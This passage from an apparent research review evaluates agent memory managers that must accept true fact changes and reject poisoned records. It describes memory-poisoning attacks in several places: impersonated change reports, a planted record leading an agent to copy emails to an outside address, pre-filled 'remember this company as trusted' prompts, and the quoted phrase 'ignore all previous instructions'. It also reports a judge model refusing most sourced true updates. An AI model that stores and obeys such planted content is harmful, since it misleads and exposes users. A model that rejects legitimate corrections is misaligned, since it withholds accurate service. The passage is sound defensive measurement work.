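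Plain accuracy would have ranked these systems differently. A-Mem answered 66.0% of the attacked questions correctly, although every selection included a planted record. The fine-tuned manager answered about 43% of those questions correctly, calculated from the published averages. Mem0 and A-Mem also answered more questions about changed facts correctly than the fine-tuned manager did. The case for fine-tuning here depends on accepting ECA as the better measure.

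There are good reasons to accept it. The attacked questions concern general knowledge, so the answering model could probably get some of them right without the memory, which it could not do for a user's home address. A planted record that did no harm this time also remains in the store. But users see only the answers, and ECA gives zero whenever the retriever misses a needed record, even if the manager is not at fault. Publishing both scores and explaining any large gap between them seems best.

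The robustness definition has some odd consequences in these results. A-Mem beats the untuned manager on standard and outdated rows, and it doesn't count as more robust only because of the fall from 5.0 to 0.0 on attacked rows. That fall is between two and three rows out of 47.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an ungated manager, "Read all", which stores every turn and passes on everything the retriever returns. On three standard benchmarks its average ECA was 70.6, higher than the fine-tuned manager's on any of the three base models they tried. It let through every attack, and its average on changed facts was 12.6. Zhao and colleagues claim that the fine-tuned manager is more robust than the untuned one, but by their own definition it is not more robust than Read all on these benchmarks, even though most people would prefer the fine-tuned manager.

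Averages within a category can also hide a loss. On FactConsolidation, a benchmark of contradictory numbered statements, fine-tuning cut ECA from 66.0 to 28.0 with one base model and from 47.3 to 18.0 with another, but gains on other tasks kept the average for changed facts from falling. In FactConsolidation, a later statement replaces an earlier one without anyone reporting a change, which is outside the paper's definition of an outdated input. The training probably taught the manager to replace a fact only when someone reports a change.

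A manager seems to learn to follow changes and to reject attacks from separate examples. When the training data contained no changes, ECA on changed facts fell to 12.7. When it contained no attacks, the manager selected a planted record 93.6% of the time, while its score on changed facts stayed at 28.5. Neither omission clearly harmed the other skill, which suggests that a manager can learn both with little loss in either.

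### The same change, true and false

In the main test sets, the changes come from conversations and the attacks from search passages about general knowledge, so a manager could do fairly well by treating the two kinds of text differently, without judging whether a particular change was real. A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues removes most of this difference. It presents each of 78 changes, such as a move to another city, in two ways. In the clean version, the user reports the change in their own turn. In the attacked version, the same first-person report appears inside a tool's output or a message from someone else.

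The fine-tuned manager led to the right answer for 70.5% of the true changes but selected the impersonated report in 75.6% of the attacked versions. The untuned manager's figures were 29.5% and 60.3%, and A-MemGuard's were 50.0% and 82.1%. The figures in each pair should not be subtracted, since the first counts answers and the second counts selections. Training increased both rates, but it improved the handling of true changes far more than it increased the acceptance of false ones. Every record had a source label that the manager could have used to reject the false reports, but it mostly did not.

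Hossain and colleagues matched their cases more closely. Their benchmark normally keeps real changes and attacks in separate episodes, which show the familiar trade-off between following updates and resisting attacks. A memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of real updates but accepted 51.6% of attacks, while a filter that trusts only the user's channel followed 74.1% and accepted 20.0%. The researchers then built 480 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, matched by topic, the kind of belief they contradict and their position in the conversation. On these pairs, the channel filter accepted 20.8% of the false claims and rejected 45.6% of the true ones. It had missed only 25.9% of true updates in the ordinary episodes, so the unmatched test overstated its performance.

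They also prove a limit that extends the Busan and Daegu example from the derivations. For any gate,

false claims accepted + true claims refused ≥ 1 − TV

where both terms are rates and TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how differently true and false claims are distributed over the features that the gate can read. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the errors add up to at least one, and it is one when they never overlap. For a gate that reads only the channel and the time since someone last confirmed the old belief, TV on the matched pairs was about 0.335. The two errors must then add up to at least 0.665, and the channel filter's errors add up to exactly that. On this sample, no cleverer use of the same two features could have reduced the total.

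A separate classifier that read the entire interaction history was right 83.5% of the time on held-out pairs, so its two error rates add up to 0.33. Earlier behaviour and corroboration therefore contain useful evidence about whether a change is real. However, language models wrote the histories from a fixed program, and the classifier may have learned some patterns specific to that program.

### Lies and updates made from the same material

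Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, put true changes and lies of the same form into a single stream. Their system stores accepted claims in a model's weights, through a small trainable add-on, rather than in an external store. Like a memory gate, it has to decide whether to accept each claim.

The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, 171 lies and 100 true changes to facts that the model already knew. About half of the lies also concerned known facts. These lies and the true changes both came from CounterFact, a data set that pairs real facts with false alternatives. The experimenters declared that some of the alternatives were now true, so a lie about a known fact can't be distinguished from a true change by its wording.

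One gate compares a claim's probability with that of the answer the original model would have given, and holds the claim back if it is much less probable. When the claims included no true changes, the gate held back 76% of lies about known facts and 27% of true new facts. On the mixed stream, it held back 77% of those lies and 75% of the true changes. This is because the gate detects disagreement with what the model already believes, and true changes disagree with those beliefs as much as lies do.

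The researchers also had two language models judge each claim. Some true claims came with a source sentence, and the prompt stated that any source given was correct. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

| Claim | phi4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| True new fact, with a source | 99 | 65 |
| True change, with a source | 30 | 40 |
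| True change, without a source | 4 | 1 |

The tests with true changes show that phi4 rejected most reports that contradicted its own beliefs, even when it was given the evidence. It would have seemed nearly perfect if it had been tested only on lies and sourced new facts.

As a remedy, Metales and Grabenheinrich let a claim bypass the judge if the prior gate had held it back and a trusted source stated the same value. The gate and bypass together raised the share of true changes learned with phi4 from 19% to 47% and lowered the number of lies among the accepted claims from 23 to 9 per thousand. Sources in that test could not be forged. In a further test with a simulated judge, an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts. The system then accepted 65 lies per thousand claims, against 41 for the judge alone, because the bypass had become the easiest way to get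 a lie accepted.

### One rate at a time

A short search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that varies both the drift rate and the adversarial share with real language models. Metales and Grabenheinrich came closest. They tested three shares of lies on streams without true changes, and added the 100 true changes only at the setting they call 30% poison. That percentage excludes the true changes, and lies made up about 25% of the whole stream.

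Other studies vary something else or test changes and attacks separately. *MemPoison* lengthened the history from 50 to 500 records, which reduced the share of corrupted answers by 11 to 25 points and lowered accuracy in the clean runs by 1 to 8 points. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports its tests of outdated facts separately from its test with a large number of lies. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of changes and attacks in the training data but not in the tests. They also fixed the attacks in advance and included only changes that speakers reported about themselves.

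We therefore don't know whether the fine-tuned manager would keep its lead if people moved more often or attacks were rarer. In the worked example, changing the drift rate alone reversed the ranking of two systems.

### A protocol for varying both

The following protocol is a synthesis of the designs described so far, not a published method, and it is untested as a whole.

1. Write a hidden timeline. Invent twenty facts about a user, give each a series of values with dates, and keep the list where no part of the system can read it. Let some old values return and use several false ones, so that a gate can't succeed by blocking values it has seen before. Divide the facts into four groups of five: facts that change and come under attack, facts that only change, facts that only come under attack, and facts that do neither. The group exposed to both matters because a gate that waits for confirmation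 is weakest just after a real change.

2. Choose a grid of drift rates and adversarial shares that includes zero for each. The cells with no attacks reproduce the tests that favour believing everything, and the cells with no changes reproduce those that favour never updating. If managers that follow those two rules do badly even there, the retriever or the answering model is probably at fault. Fix the number of changes and attacks in each stream instead of leaving it to chance.

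3. Build the streams in twins. Each sentence that reports a true change in one stream appears in its twin as a lie, with the same wording, channel and date. The lie should be as ordinary as the one in *Utility Under Attack*, where a user has 20 playlists and a planted record claims 15, in the same format as the genuine records. Use several channels, so that some true changes arrive through doubtful ones and some lies through trusted ones.

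4. Check the twins for leaks. In some pairs, make everything before the critical sentence identical as well. For a gate that decides on arrival, the rates of accepting lies and refusing true changes should then add up to one, as derived earlier. If they add up to clearly less, something such as a file name or a timestamp is giving the label away. In the other pairs, supply honest clues such as the source's past record.

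5. Ask before revealing. At each test point, copy the store, ask the question, save the answer and the selected records, and throw the copy away. Only then deliver the next observation, which may contain the correct value. Do not tell the system whether it was right unless it would find out in real use.

6. Run the controls on the same streams. These are the ungated baseline in both forms (overwriting the old value and keeping it beside the new one), a random gate with the same acceptance rate, an oracle gate, a frozen memory, no memory and the full history. If the gate may put questions to the user, allow the baseline as many. When Hossain and colleagues did this for one baseline, the attack success rate against it fell from 34.8% to 30.5% without any change to its rule for replacing old values.

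7. Score the four groups of facts separately. For each, report accuracy, ECA, and the shares of answers that give an outdated value, give the attacker's value or abstain. Also report how many true changes the gate refused. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which tests a defence based on the origin of each record, includes legitimate actions in its tests for this reason: blocking everything would also bring attack success to zero.

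8. Subtract the ungated score from the gated score in every cell and present the differences as a surface over the grid, with the region below zero marked. Do this for each group of facts, since a gate may help the attacked facts and harm the ones that only change.

9. Freeze the gate and repeat the attacked cells with an attacker who knows its rule. Tune nothing on the streams used for the final scores.

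### A small grid with run counts

If each of the twenty facts comes up in twenty observations, a stream has 400 observations. The drift rate h applies only to the ten facts that can change, and the adversarial share ε only to the ten under attack. The adversarial share of the whole stream is therefore half the value of ε in the grid, and a paper should report both numbers.

At h = 0.01 a stream contains only two true changes, so those cells need more streams than the others. The last three columns show the predicted gain or loss, in percentage points, from using the three-of-five gate instead of last-write-wins on facts exposed to both rates. These predictions come from the earlier formulas, and an experiment would replace them with measurements.

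| h | Streams per cell | True changes per cell | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | +9.1 | +13.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | −2.0 | +6.9 | +11.4 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 800 | −19.0 | −12.1 | −7.6 |

The gate loses everywhere in the bottom row, and it loses in the middle row when there are no attacks. Scoring should begin at the fifth observation of each fact, because the gate's window isn't full before then.

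The grid needs 540 streams. Running the gated system and the seven controls on every stream takes 4,320 runs. The four cells where both rates are above zero contain 2,000 true changes in total, each with a false twin.

Hostile observations replace honest ones in this grid. The oracle gate lacks the same true reports as the other systems, so its score shows how much accuracy drops when those reports are missing.

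This design requires a moderate amount of compute. Four of the eight systems call the memory manager at every observation, which adds up to 864,000 calls. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per turn for their fine-tuned manager on a single H100 GPU. At that speed, the calls would take about 94 hours, not counting the answering model or any extra calls by the gate.

A second round should add cells near the edge of the losing region instead of spreading them evenly. For this gate, the edge calculated from the formulas is at ε ≈ 0.02 when h is 0.01, and at h ≈ 0.04 when ε is 0.1. For a real system, the first round of measurements would show roughly where the edge is.

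## Errors in the measurement itself

The scores with and without a gate both depend on a grader, a sample of questions and often a model running on a company's servers. An error in any of these can make two equally good memories look different, or hide a real difference.

### Two scores for the same answers

Researchers grade free-text answers in two main ways. Token overlap, also called token-F1, compares words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

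F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The other way is to give a language model the question and the reference answer, and ask it whether the answer being graded is right. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* applied both methods to the same LoCoMo answers from Nous. The last column of the table gives the percentage of words in the reference answers that appeared anywhere in the text retrieved for the answering model.

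| Question type | Token overlap | Model judge | Reference words retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 44.66 | 63.50 | 86.07 |
| Several facts combined | 23.48 | 55.32 | 75.35 |
| Time | 51.10 | 58.57 | 61.82 |
| Open-domain | 10.54 | 62.50 | 47.50 |
| Average | 32.45 | 59.97 | 67.69 |

The open-domain questions rank last by token overlap but second by the judge's scores. The author concludes that the judge gave credit for answers the retrieved text didn't support. That probably explains part of the gap, though a correct answer can also use words that never appeared in the conversation. An earlier version of the preprint labelled the judge's scores "F1", so anyone comparing them with another system's real F1 scores would have seen a lead of up to 52 points that came from the mislabelling.

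Scoring answers by token overlap introduces its own errors, some of which matter a great deal when facts change. If the reference is "lives in Seoul", the correct answer "Seoul" scores 0.50, while the wrong answer "no longer lives in Seoul" scores 0.75. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, call the first error the "paraphrase penalty" and the second the "negation trap".

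Researchers graded five memory systems with three different judging prompts. They consider the rankings robust, and the bottom three systems kept their places under every prompt, but the order of the top two changed. MAGMA, which some of the researchers built, led Nemori by 6.8 points under the prompt from MAGMA's own paper and by 1.6 under a third prompt, but trailed by 4.0 under the prompt from Nemori's paper. A difference of a few points between a gated and an ungated system could therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

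### Wrong references and a lenient judge

Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found errors in 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One answer specifies a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. Another gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". Penfield develops its own memory system, so it has a stake in the findings, but it published the full list of errors and the scripts so others can check them.

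Most of these errors should lower the scores of gated and ungated systems about equally. The exception is 24 questions whose reference answers attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A gate that uses provenance has to track who said what, so it will tend to contradict those answers, while a memory that confuses the speakers may match them by accident. This could lower the gated system's score by up to 1.6 points.

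The judge is the larger problem. The auditors wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and graded them with gpt-4o-mini, using the settings and prompts from published evaluations. The judge caught about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic but none of the details. Real systems make a mixture of mistakes, so the second figure isn't the judge's error rate on them.

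The mixture can affect a comparison in two ways. Let p be a system's true accuracy, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The published score is then

score = a·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate f. If these rates are the same for both systems, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by a − f. With a = 1 and f = 0.63, a gate that actually lowers accuracy by ten points appears to lower it by only 3.7.

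If the judge accepts wrong answers from one system more often than from another, it can give equally accurate systems different scores. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly. When the system with ungated memory is wrong, it names the attacker's city, and the judge accepts 11% of these errors. The system with gated memory has rejected the record it needed, so its wrong answers say only vaguely that the user has moved, and the judge accepts 63% of them. The ungated system then scores 64% and the gated one 85%.

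An experimenter who wrote the timeline knows the possible values in advance and can avoid much of this. A program can sort each answer into current, outdated, attacker's or none of these by matching it against a list of accepted spellings. The list has to include the different ways of writing the same value. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised a benchmark. Answers that the program can't sort still need a judge, and the experimenter should first test that judge on planted wrong answers of each kind.

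### What two judges can agree on

Zhao and colleagues used gemma-4-31B-it both to write the answers and, in separate calls, to judge them. To check that the scores didn't depend on this choice, they had GLM-5.2, a model from another family, grade 210 of the answers again. The two judges agreed on 94%. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.88:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

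Chance agreement works out to about 50% from these figures, and the judges agreed far more often than that. This is good evidence that another competent judge would give similar scores.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the grades are correct. Two judges who compare an answer with the same wrong reference will both mark the right answer wrong. If both follow a lenient prompt, they may accept the same vague answers and agree perfectly. Testing correctness requires either having graders read the original conversation or planting errors in answers to see whether the judges catch them.

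An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which answers the judges disagree on. If they disagree on six per cent of 210 answers, that is about twelve disagreements. Suppose half of the 210 answers came from a gated system and half from an ungated one. If all twelve disagreements were on gated answers and in the same direction, changing the judge would move the gated system's score by more than 11 points. The sample may also contain very few attacked questions. They made up 47 of the 1,510 rows in the main test, so a proportional sample of 210 would include six or seven. Evaluators should therefore report agreement rates separately for each system and each kind of question.

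### How much 47 questions can show

On the 47 attacked questions, the fine-tuned manager of Zhao and colleagues had an ECA of 34.0%, and the defence A-MemGuard had 21.3%. These are 16 and 10 successes. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with such a count:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The interval is about 22–48% for the fine-tuned manager and 12–35% for A-MemGuard.

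Because both managers faced the same questions, whether they differ should be judged by how often one succeeded where the other failed, not by whether their intervals overlap. The fine-tuned manager answered six more questions correctly. If it succeeded on six questions that the other failed, and the reverse never happened, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If those counts were ten and four, the figure would be 18%. Both cases produce the same two totals, so the totals alone can't show how strong the evidence is.

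The fine-tuned manager's advantage over the untuned one is much clearer. Across these 47 questions and 50 from the AgentPoison benchmark, fine-tuning turned 21 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. If the questions are independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about three times in ten thousand. Fine-tuning therefore very probably helped against these attacks, but its lead over A-MemGuard could be luck. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

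Small samples are a common problem in this field. Penfield says in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems within LoCoMo's question categories can't be distinguished from noise.

A count of zero also needs an interval. If an attack fails in all 400 trials, the largest success rate still compatible with that result at the 95% level solves

(1 − q)^400 = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 0.75%, or roughly 3/n. (The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), or 0.95%.) An attacker who could make a thousand attempts at a rate of 0.75% would expect seven or eight successes. Both limits assume 400 independent trials, unlike those in the flood simulation for Nous.

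### Episodes as the unit

Questions within one episode draw on the same memory. If the manager fails to record the move to Seoul, that one omission may cause wrong answers to later questions about a dentist, a commute and a parcel. Counting these as three independent failures makes the result look more certain than it is.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) gives an extreme example of such clustering. In each of 360 trials, an agent received a planted record of a past case that suggested copying emails to an outside address. The agent directed an email there in 141 trials (39%). It did so in all 60 meeting follow-ups, 58 of 60 incident reports, and none of 60 compliance reports. Running more meeting follow-ups would have revealed little about any other task.

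The study mainly tested whether the agent's log of tool calls would include a call fetching the planted record. In this setting, the software inserted the record into the prompt automatically, and the log contained no such call in any of the 141 successful attacks. If the attacks are treated as independent, the upper limit on the rate of such calls is 2.7%. However, the attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios, and counting scenarios instead of attacks raises the limit to 29.9%. In another part of the study, there were no events in 58 trials, which gives an upper limit of 6.2% by trial and 19.4% by scenario. Bringing the limit under 10% requires 35 scenarios with no events.

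Leong at first counted too many scenarios. The design listed 36, but one of the settings that distinguished them never reached the program that wrote the planted text, so there were only 12 different texts, each under three labels. Counting distinct texts before running a test would catch this kind of mistake.

The true precision usually lies between the two extremes. If each episode has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results within an episode, the effective number of independent questions is

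n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Zhao and colleagues' 1,510 rows come from 29 episodes, an average of 52 rows each. If the episodes were equal in size, a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1 between rows in the same episode would make the data equivalent to about 250 independent rows. With ρ = 1, the data would be equivalent to 29.

Running the gated and ungated systems on the same episodes recovers some of the lost precision. An episode with many hard questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect. Suppose each system's score has a standard deviation of 15 points across 40 episodes, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The 95% interval for the difference between their mean scores is about ±6.6 points if the systems run on separate sets of 40 episodes and ±2.9 if they run on the same 40.

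A *paired cluster bootstrap* turns this into an interval without assuming a value for ρ. It draws whole episodes at random with replacement, keeps both systems' results for each one, and calculates the difference in scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Zhao and colleagues use this method, resampling whole episodes for changed facts but single questions for attacks. Single questions may be too small a unit, because the passages for one question enter the memory among passages for others. The method fails when no episode contains an event, since every resample then gives exactly zero. The zero-event formula works better in that case, with n as the number of episodes.

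### When the model changes during the test

A *served model* is one that the experimenter reaches over a network, usually by a name such as gpt-4.1. The provider can change the model behind the name, so during a memory test that runs for weeks, the experimenter may mistake a change in the model for a change in the facts.

Leong came across this problem while measuring false alarms on harmless tasks. For one model that was supposed to share a document, the false-alarm rate differed by a factor of about 44 between two collection dates. The detector had not changed. What had changed was how often the model completed the task, and

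false alarms per session = P(model reaches the action) × P(alarm, given the action)

If a detector flags 90% of completed shares, the false-alarm rate is 36% when the model completes 40% of its tasks and 0.9% when it completes 1%. A report that gave only the overall rate would make the detector seem to have improved greatly. Leong couldn't determine why completion changed, because neither collection recorded which model version was answering.

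For each response, the experimenter should save the model identifier that the provider returns, not just the name in the request. They should also save any version code, the time and the sampling settings. For a model run locally, a hash of the weight file identifies the exact version. The experimenter should record the same details for the judge, the memory manager and the embedding model, since a change in any of them can affect the score.

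The log should also include the full prompt and the raw output. In one of Leong's comparisons, an automatic check confirmed that two groups of trials used the same scenarios, but the program then added a hint about searching memory to one group's prompts. Leong also withdrew an earlier evaluation of 965 sessions because no surviving script or result file could reproduce it.

Version codes may be missing or may not reflect every change, so the timeline's unchanging facts provide another check. If accuracy on changed facts falls from 80% to 65% while accuracy on fixed facts falls from 90% to 78%, only three of the fifteen points are specific to the changed facts. This assumes that a change in the model affects both kinds of question equally, which it may not if, for example, the new version relies more on older records. Alternating gated and ungated runs over the same days helps separate the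 effect of the gate from that of a model update, because the update then affects both systems.

If the model behind the memory manager changes for a week, the records it wrote that week stay in the store after the old version returns. With saved copies of the store, evaluators can separate changes in how the system answers questions from changes in how it writes records. They can test the answering by asking the same questions of an old copy with the current answering model, and test the writing by replaying the same observations from that copy with the current manager.

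## Dated records and deployed systems

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the drift rate h and the adversarial share ε themselves. The values that occur in practice matter because, in the worked example, the gate began to help when ε passed roughly 2h and did harm at every ε once h passed about 6.4%. Field data can supply these values and can also be used to check assumptions that simulations make for convenience, such as lies arriving evenly over time. Public records give usable change rates for encyclopedia text and rough rates for hostile edits. Nobody seems to have published either rate for the private memories of assistants.

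### Replaying dated records

In a replay test, the experimenter feeds the memory dated real-world records, such as news reports, encyclopedia edits or software release notes, in date order. At each test date, the experimenter asks what is true that day, and the system can use only what has arrived so far. The changes in these records occur at their natural rate and are described in people's own words, and the mistakes are ones people really made.

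Wikidata, the public database behind StaleBench, is an obvious source of dated records. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has received more than two billion edits and receives another 300 to 1,100 every minute. The full history exists only as a long series of snapshots. The paper's tool compares each snapshot of an item with the previous one and records each difference as a row with the time, editor, old value and new value. Sorted by time, the rows are close to a ready-made stream of changes.

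The rows don't include the reason for an edit, so a new mayor, a corrected mistake and a prank all appear as a changed value. An editor who adds an end date to the old value is probably recording a change in the world, while one who overwrites it may be correcting an error. An experimenter who treats every edit as a true change will include some pranks in the answer key.

Several benchmarks use dated material. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) turns successive Wikidata snapshots into questions that test ways of editing a model's knowledge. Each step has 27,000 to 69,000 filtered updates. *HelloFresh* (2024) draws on streams of real editorial decisions from Wikipedia and X's Community Notes. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Cao and Li that uses time-stamped evidence about real events. In it, models had trouble staying consistent as the facts changed, both with retrieval and with further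 learning.

### Why a replay can mislead

An answering model trained in 2025 has already learned who won the 2024 elections. In a replay that starts in 2023, it may name a winner before the election takes place. After the election date, it can answer correctly from its training, so a memory system that stored nothing is still scored as correct.

What a model learned in training can also make a good memory look bad. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses 8,746 records of changes in five kinds of post, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. It looks for cases where a model names the old holder when asked plainly but the new one when the question specifies the year. In those cases the model had learned about the change and still gave the outdated name, so a stale answer in a replay need not come from the memory. Running the no-memory control at every test date detects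 much of this effect. Events after the model's training cut-off are less affected, but each new model's training data covers some of them.

Dates in a record can also be late, because an edit is dated when someone types it, not when the fact changed. *WikiBigEdit* found, among 10,409 questions with date information, that many updates changed facts older than the edit. Suppose a minister resigns on 3 March and the database records the change on 17 March. A system that has read the news and names the successor on 10 March is right, but the replay marks it wrong. If a post changes hands about once in two years and the record lags by two weeks, the record is out of date about 2% of the time, which is as large as many of the differences between memory systems. The experimenter should keep two dates for each value, one for when it became true and one for when the record first included it, and score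 the answers against both.

The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. Murshed asked only about facts that had changed, because a fact that never changes can't produce a stale answer. This is sensible for studying stale answers, but the scores don't carry over to everyday use. Suppose one memory system correctly answers 90% of questions about changed facts and 85% of other questions, while a second correctly answers 60% and 95%. The first leads by 30 points on changed facts. But if changed facts make up 5% of real questions, the second leads by 8 points overall, and the first leads only when their share exceeds 25%.

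The same selection inflates any drift rate estimated from such a set. If facts change at random, once in twenty years on average, about 39% of them change at least once over ten years, and those average 1.27 changes each. An estimate based only on the facts that changed would be about 2.5 times the true rate.

### How fast facts change

To avoid that error, an estimate has to include the values that haven't changed yet. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) does this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A value's lifetime ends when a meaningfully different value replaces it. A value that hasn't been replaced counts as having lasted at least until now.

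On 107 Wikipedia articles, opening sentences typically lasted between 48 and 63 days, while categories and identifiers were never replaced. If a sentence lasts 55 days on average and is equally likely to change on any day, h is 1.8% for a memory that reads the article daily and 12% for one that reads it weekly. The three-of-five gate could help the daily reader, but it would harm the weekly reader whatever the attackers did.

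Karhade also found that older values were less likely to be replaced. The model makes the chance of replacement at age t proportional to

t^(κ−1)

and κ was below 1 in every group of Wikipedia content. With κ = 0.5, a value that has stood for four months is half as likely to change on the next day as one that has stood for one month. The worked example assumed a constant h, so it would misjudge both. A gate might reasonably ask for more evidence before it replaces a long-standing value.

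However, a falling rate can also appear when a group mixes different kinds of facts. If half the values change every week and half never change, the values that remain are increasingly the permanent ones, although no single value has become more stable. Karhade reports the same pattern in 1,163 patient records, except for chemotherapy drugs, but a simulator generated those patients.

A more basic problem is that these are changes in text, and an editor can rewrite an opening sentence when no fact has changed. *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) followed every sentence, heading and link through the full history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026. Of all the sentences ever written there, 60.6% were still present, compared with 79.9% of headings and 9.0% of external links in article bodies. The links were probably removed because the site's guidelines discourage them, whether or not they were accurate.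 The method can also miss a change in fact. It treats a sentence as the same one if about half of its characters match, so changing "Lives in Busan" to "Lives in Seoul" would not count as a new sentence.

Few published figures show how often facts outside encyclopedias change. Singh and colleagues took the employee turnover rate for their simulated company from national labour statistics, but they found no public source for how often software licences change hands or prices change, so they relied on practitioners' judgement. With scheduled refreshes, prices at most a week old caused 14 of the 15 stale answers, while contract terms up to 29 days old caused almost none because contracts rarely changed. This suggests that an operator needs to measure the rate of change for each type of fact, since an average over the whole store would hide these differences.

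### What scans and edit histories count

Hostile input is harder to count than changes in facts, and each published figure has a different denominator. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched half of a large public web crawl from October 2025 for text addressed to AI systems, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Google ran a similar scan on several editions of the same crawl. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email for prompts that try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. On open wikis, the nearest measure is the share of edits that other editors undid.

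| Source | Found | Out of | Share | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages | 1.2 billion web addresses | 0.0008% | 3,963 phrases, then validation with manual checks |
| Google | No count given | 2–3 billion pages per edition | Unknown | Phrases, then a language model, then manual checks |
| Microsoft | 50 prompts from 31 companies | No total given | Unknown | Review of AI-related links in email |
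| *HelloFresh* | About 300,000 reverted edits | About 7 million Wikipedia edits in January 2024 | 4.3% | Reverts by editors |
| Joubert | 8.2 million reverted edits | 153.6 million edits since 2001 | 5.3% | Page returns to one of its 15 previous versions |

None of the figures in the table measures the share of memory writes that are hostile, and as of October 2026 no assistant operator appears to have published that share. It can't be calculated from the table without knowing which pages, links and edits reach a memory manager and how many of them it stores.

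### Planted instructions in pages and links

Even as a count of hostile pages, the figure of 0.0008% could be too high or too low. Many of the instructions aren't attacks on users. Across a wider collection of 15,387 instructions, Khodayari and colleagues classed about 4,000 as attempts to protect a site's content, 3,000 as ways of detecting bots and 1,500 as attempts to manipulate someone's reputation, which is the kind closest to planting a memory. The pages also come from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and one template, which asks for a story on some topic, fills 1,463 pages on two hosts. Including or missing a few hosts could therefore change the share considerably.

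The scan could also have missed instructions, because it found only those that used known phrases on pages open to a crawler. For example, a site could show an instruction only to AI agents, and much of social media is behind a login. For memory, the larger omission is false statements of fact planted for assistants to store. "The user has relocated to Daegu" contains no instruction, so a search of this kind would miss it. Nobody has counted such statements.

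The planted instructions that the scan found tend to stay online. Among pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% of the copies already contained an instruction, so an agent that returns to a site may receive the same text many times. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 0.2% of runs on the raw response. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would store the instruction.

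Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and that the attempts were mostly crude, many of them pranks or experiments. Google gives no count, so the growth could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

The prompts that Microsoft found are much closer to a memory attack. A "Summarize with AI" button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The 31 companies behind these prompts were all real businesses, and free software for making the buttons is available. Because the text enters through the user's own input box, a gate that trusts the user's channel would let it in, much as the channel filter in *CAPTURE* let in attacks that users had pasted.

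The figure of 50 counts distinct prompts, not links, clicks or successful writes, and Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time. It is probably an undercount, because a button on a web page shows up in email traffic only if someone sends the link. A company that uses Microsoft's security tools could collect some of the data needed for a denominator. The published search queries look for links to assistants whose prompts include words such as "remember" or "trusted". Removing the word filter would count all links with pre-filled prompts, and a further query counts clicks. The assistant's operator would still have to supply data on how many clicks led to stored records.

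The share of pages altered can also differ greatly from the share of page views affected. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) compared Russian Wikipedia with an altered copy. Only about 1.75% of the articles had been changed, but they accounted for about 14.2% of the original site's page views. Someone who targets popular pages can therefore reach a much larger share of readers than the share of pages they alter. The injected instructions on the web may instead reach a smaller share of readers than of pages, since they were rarer on the most popular sites.

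### Reverted edits on open wikis

In 2017 someone edited Wikidata to list the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem, and iPhones gave that answer to users who asked what the anthem was. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* to show how a false edit to an open database can reach an assistant.

Reverts are a poor proxy for such edits. In their Wikidata sample, 57.7% of the reverted edits came from people undoing their own work or from "edit wars", in which editors keep reverting each other. If the same share applied to French Wikipedia, excluding those edits would reduce its 5.3% to about 2.2%, and some of the remainder would still be honest mistakes. French Wikipedia does have edit wars, since almost a tenth of the reverted edits in Joubert's data were themselves reverts. The method also misses vandalism that an editor repaired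 by rewriting the sentence, and the data exclude deleted pages and suppressed revisions, which probably contained some of the worst cases.

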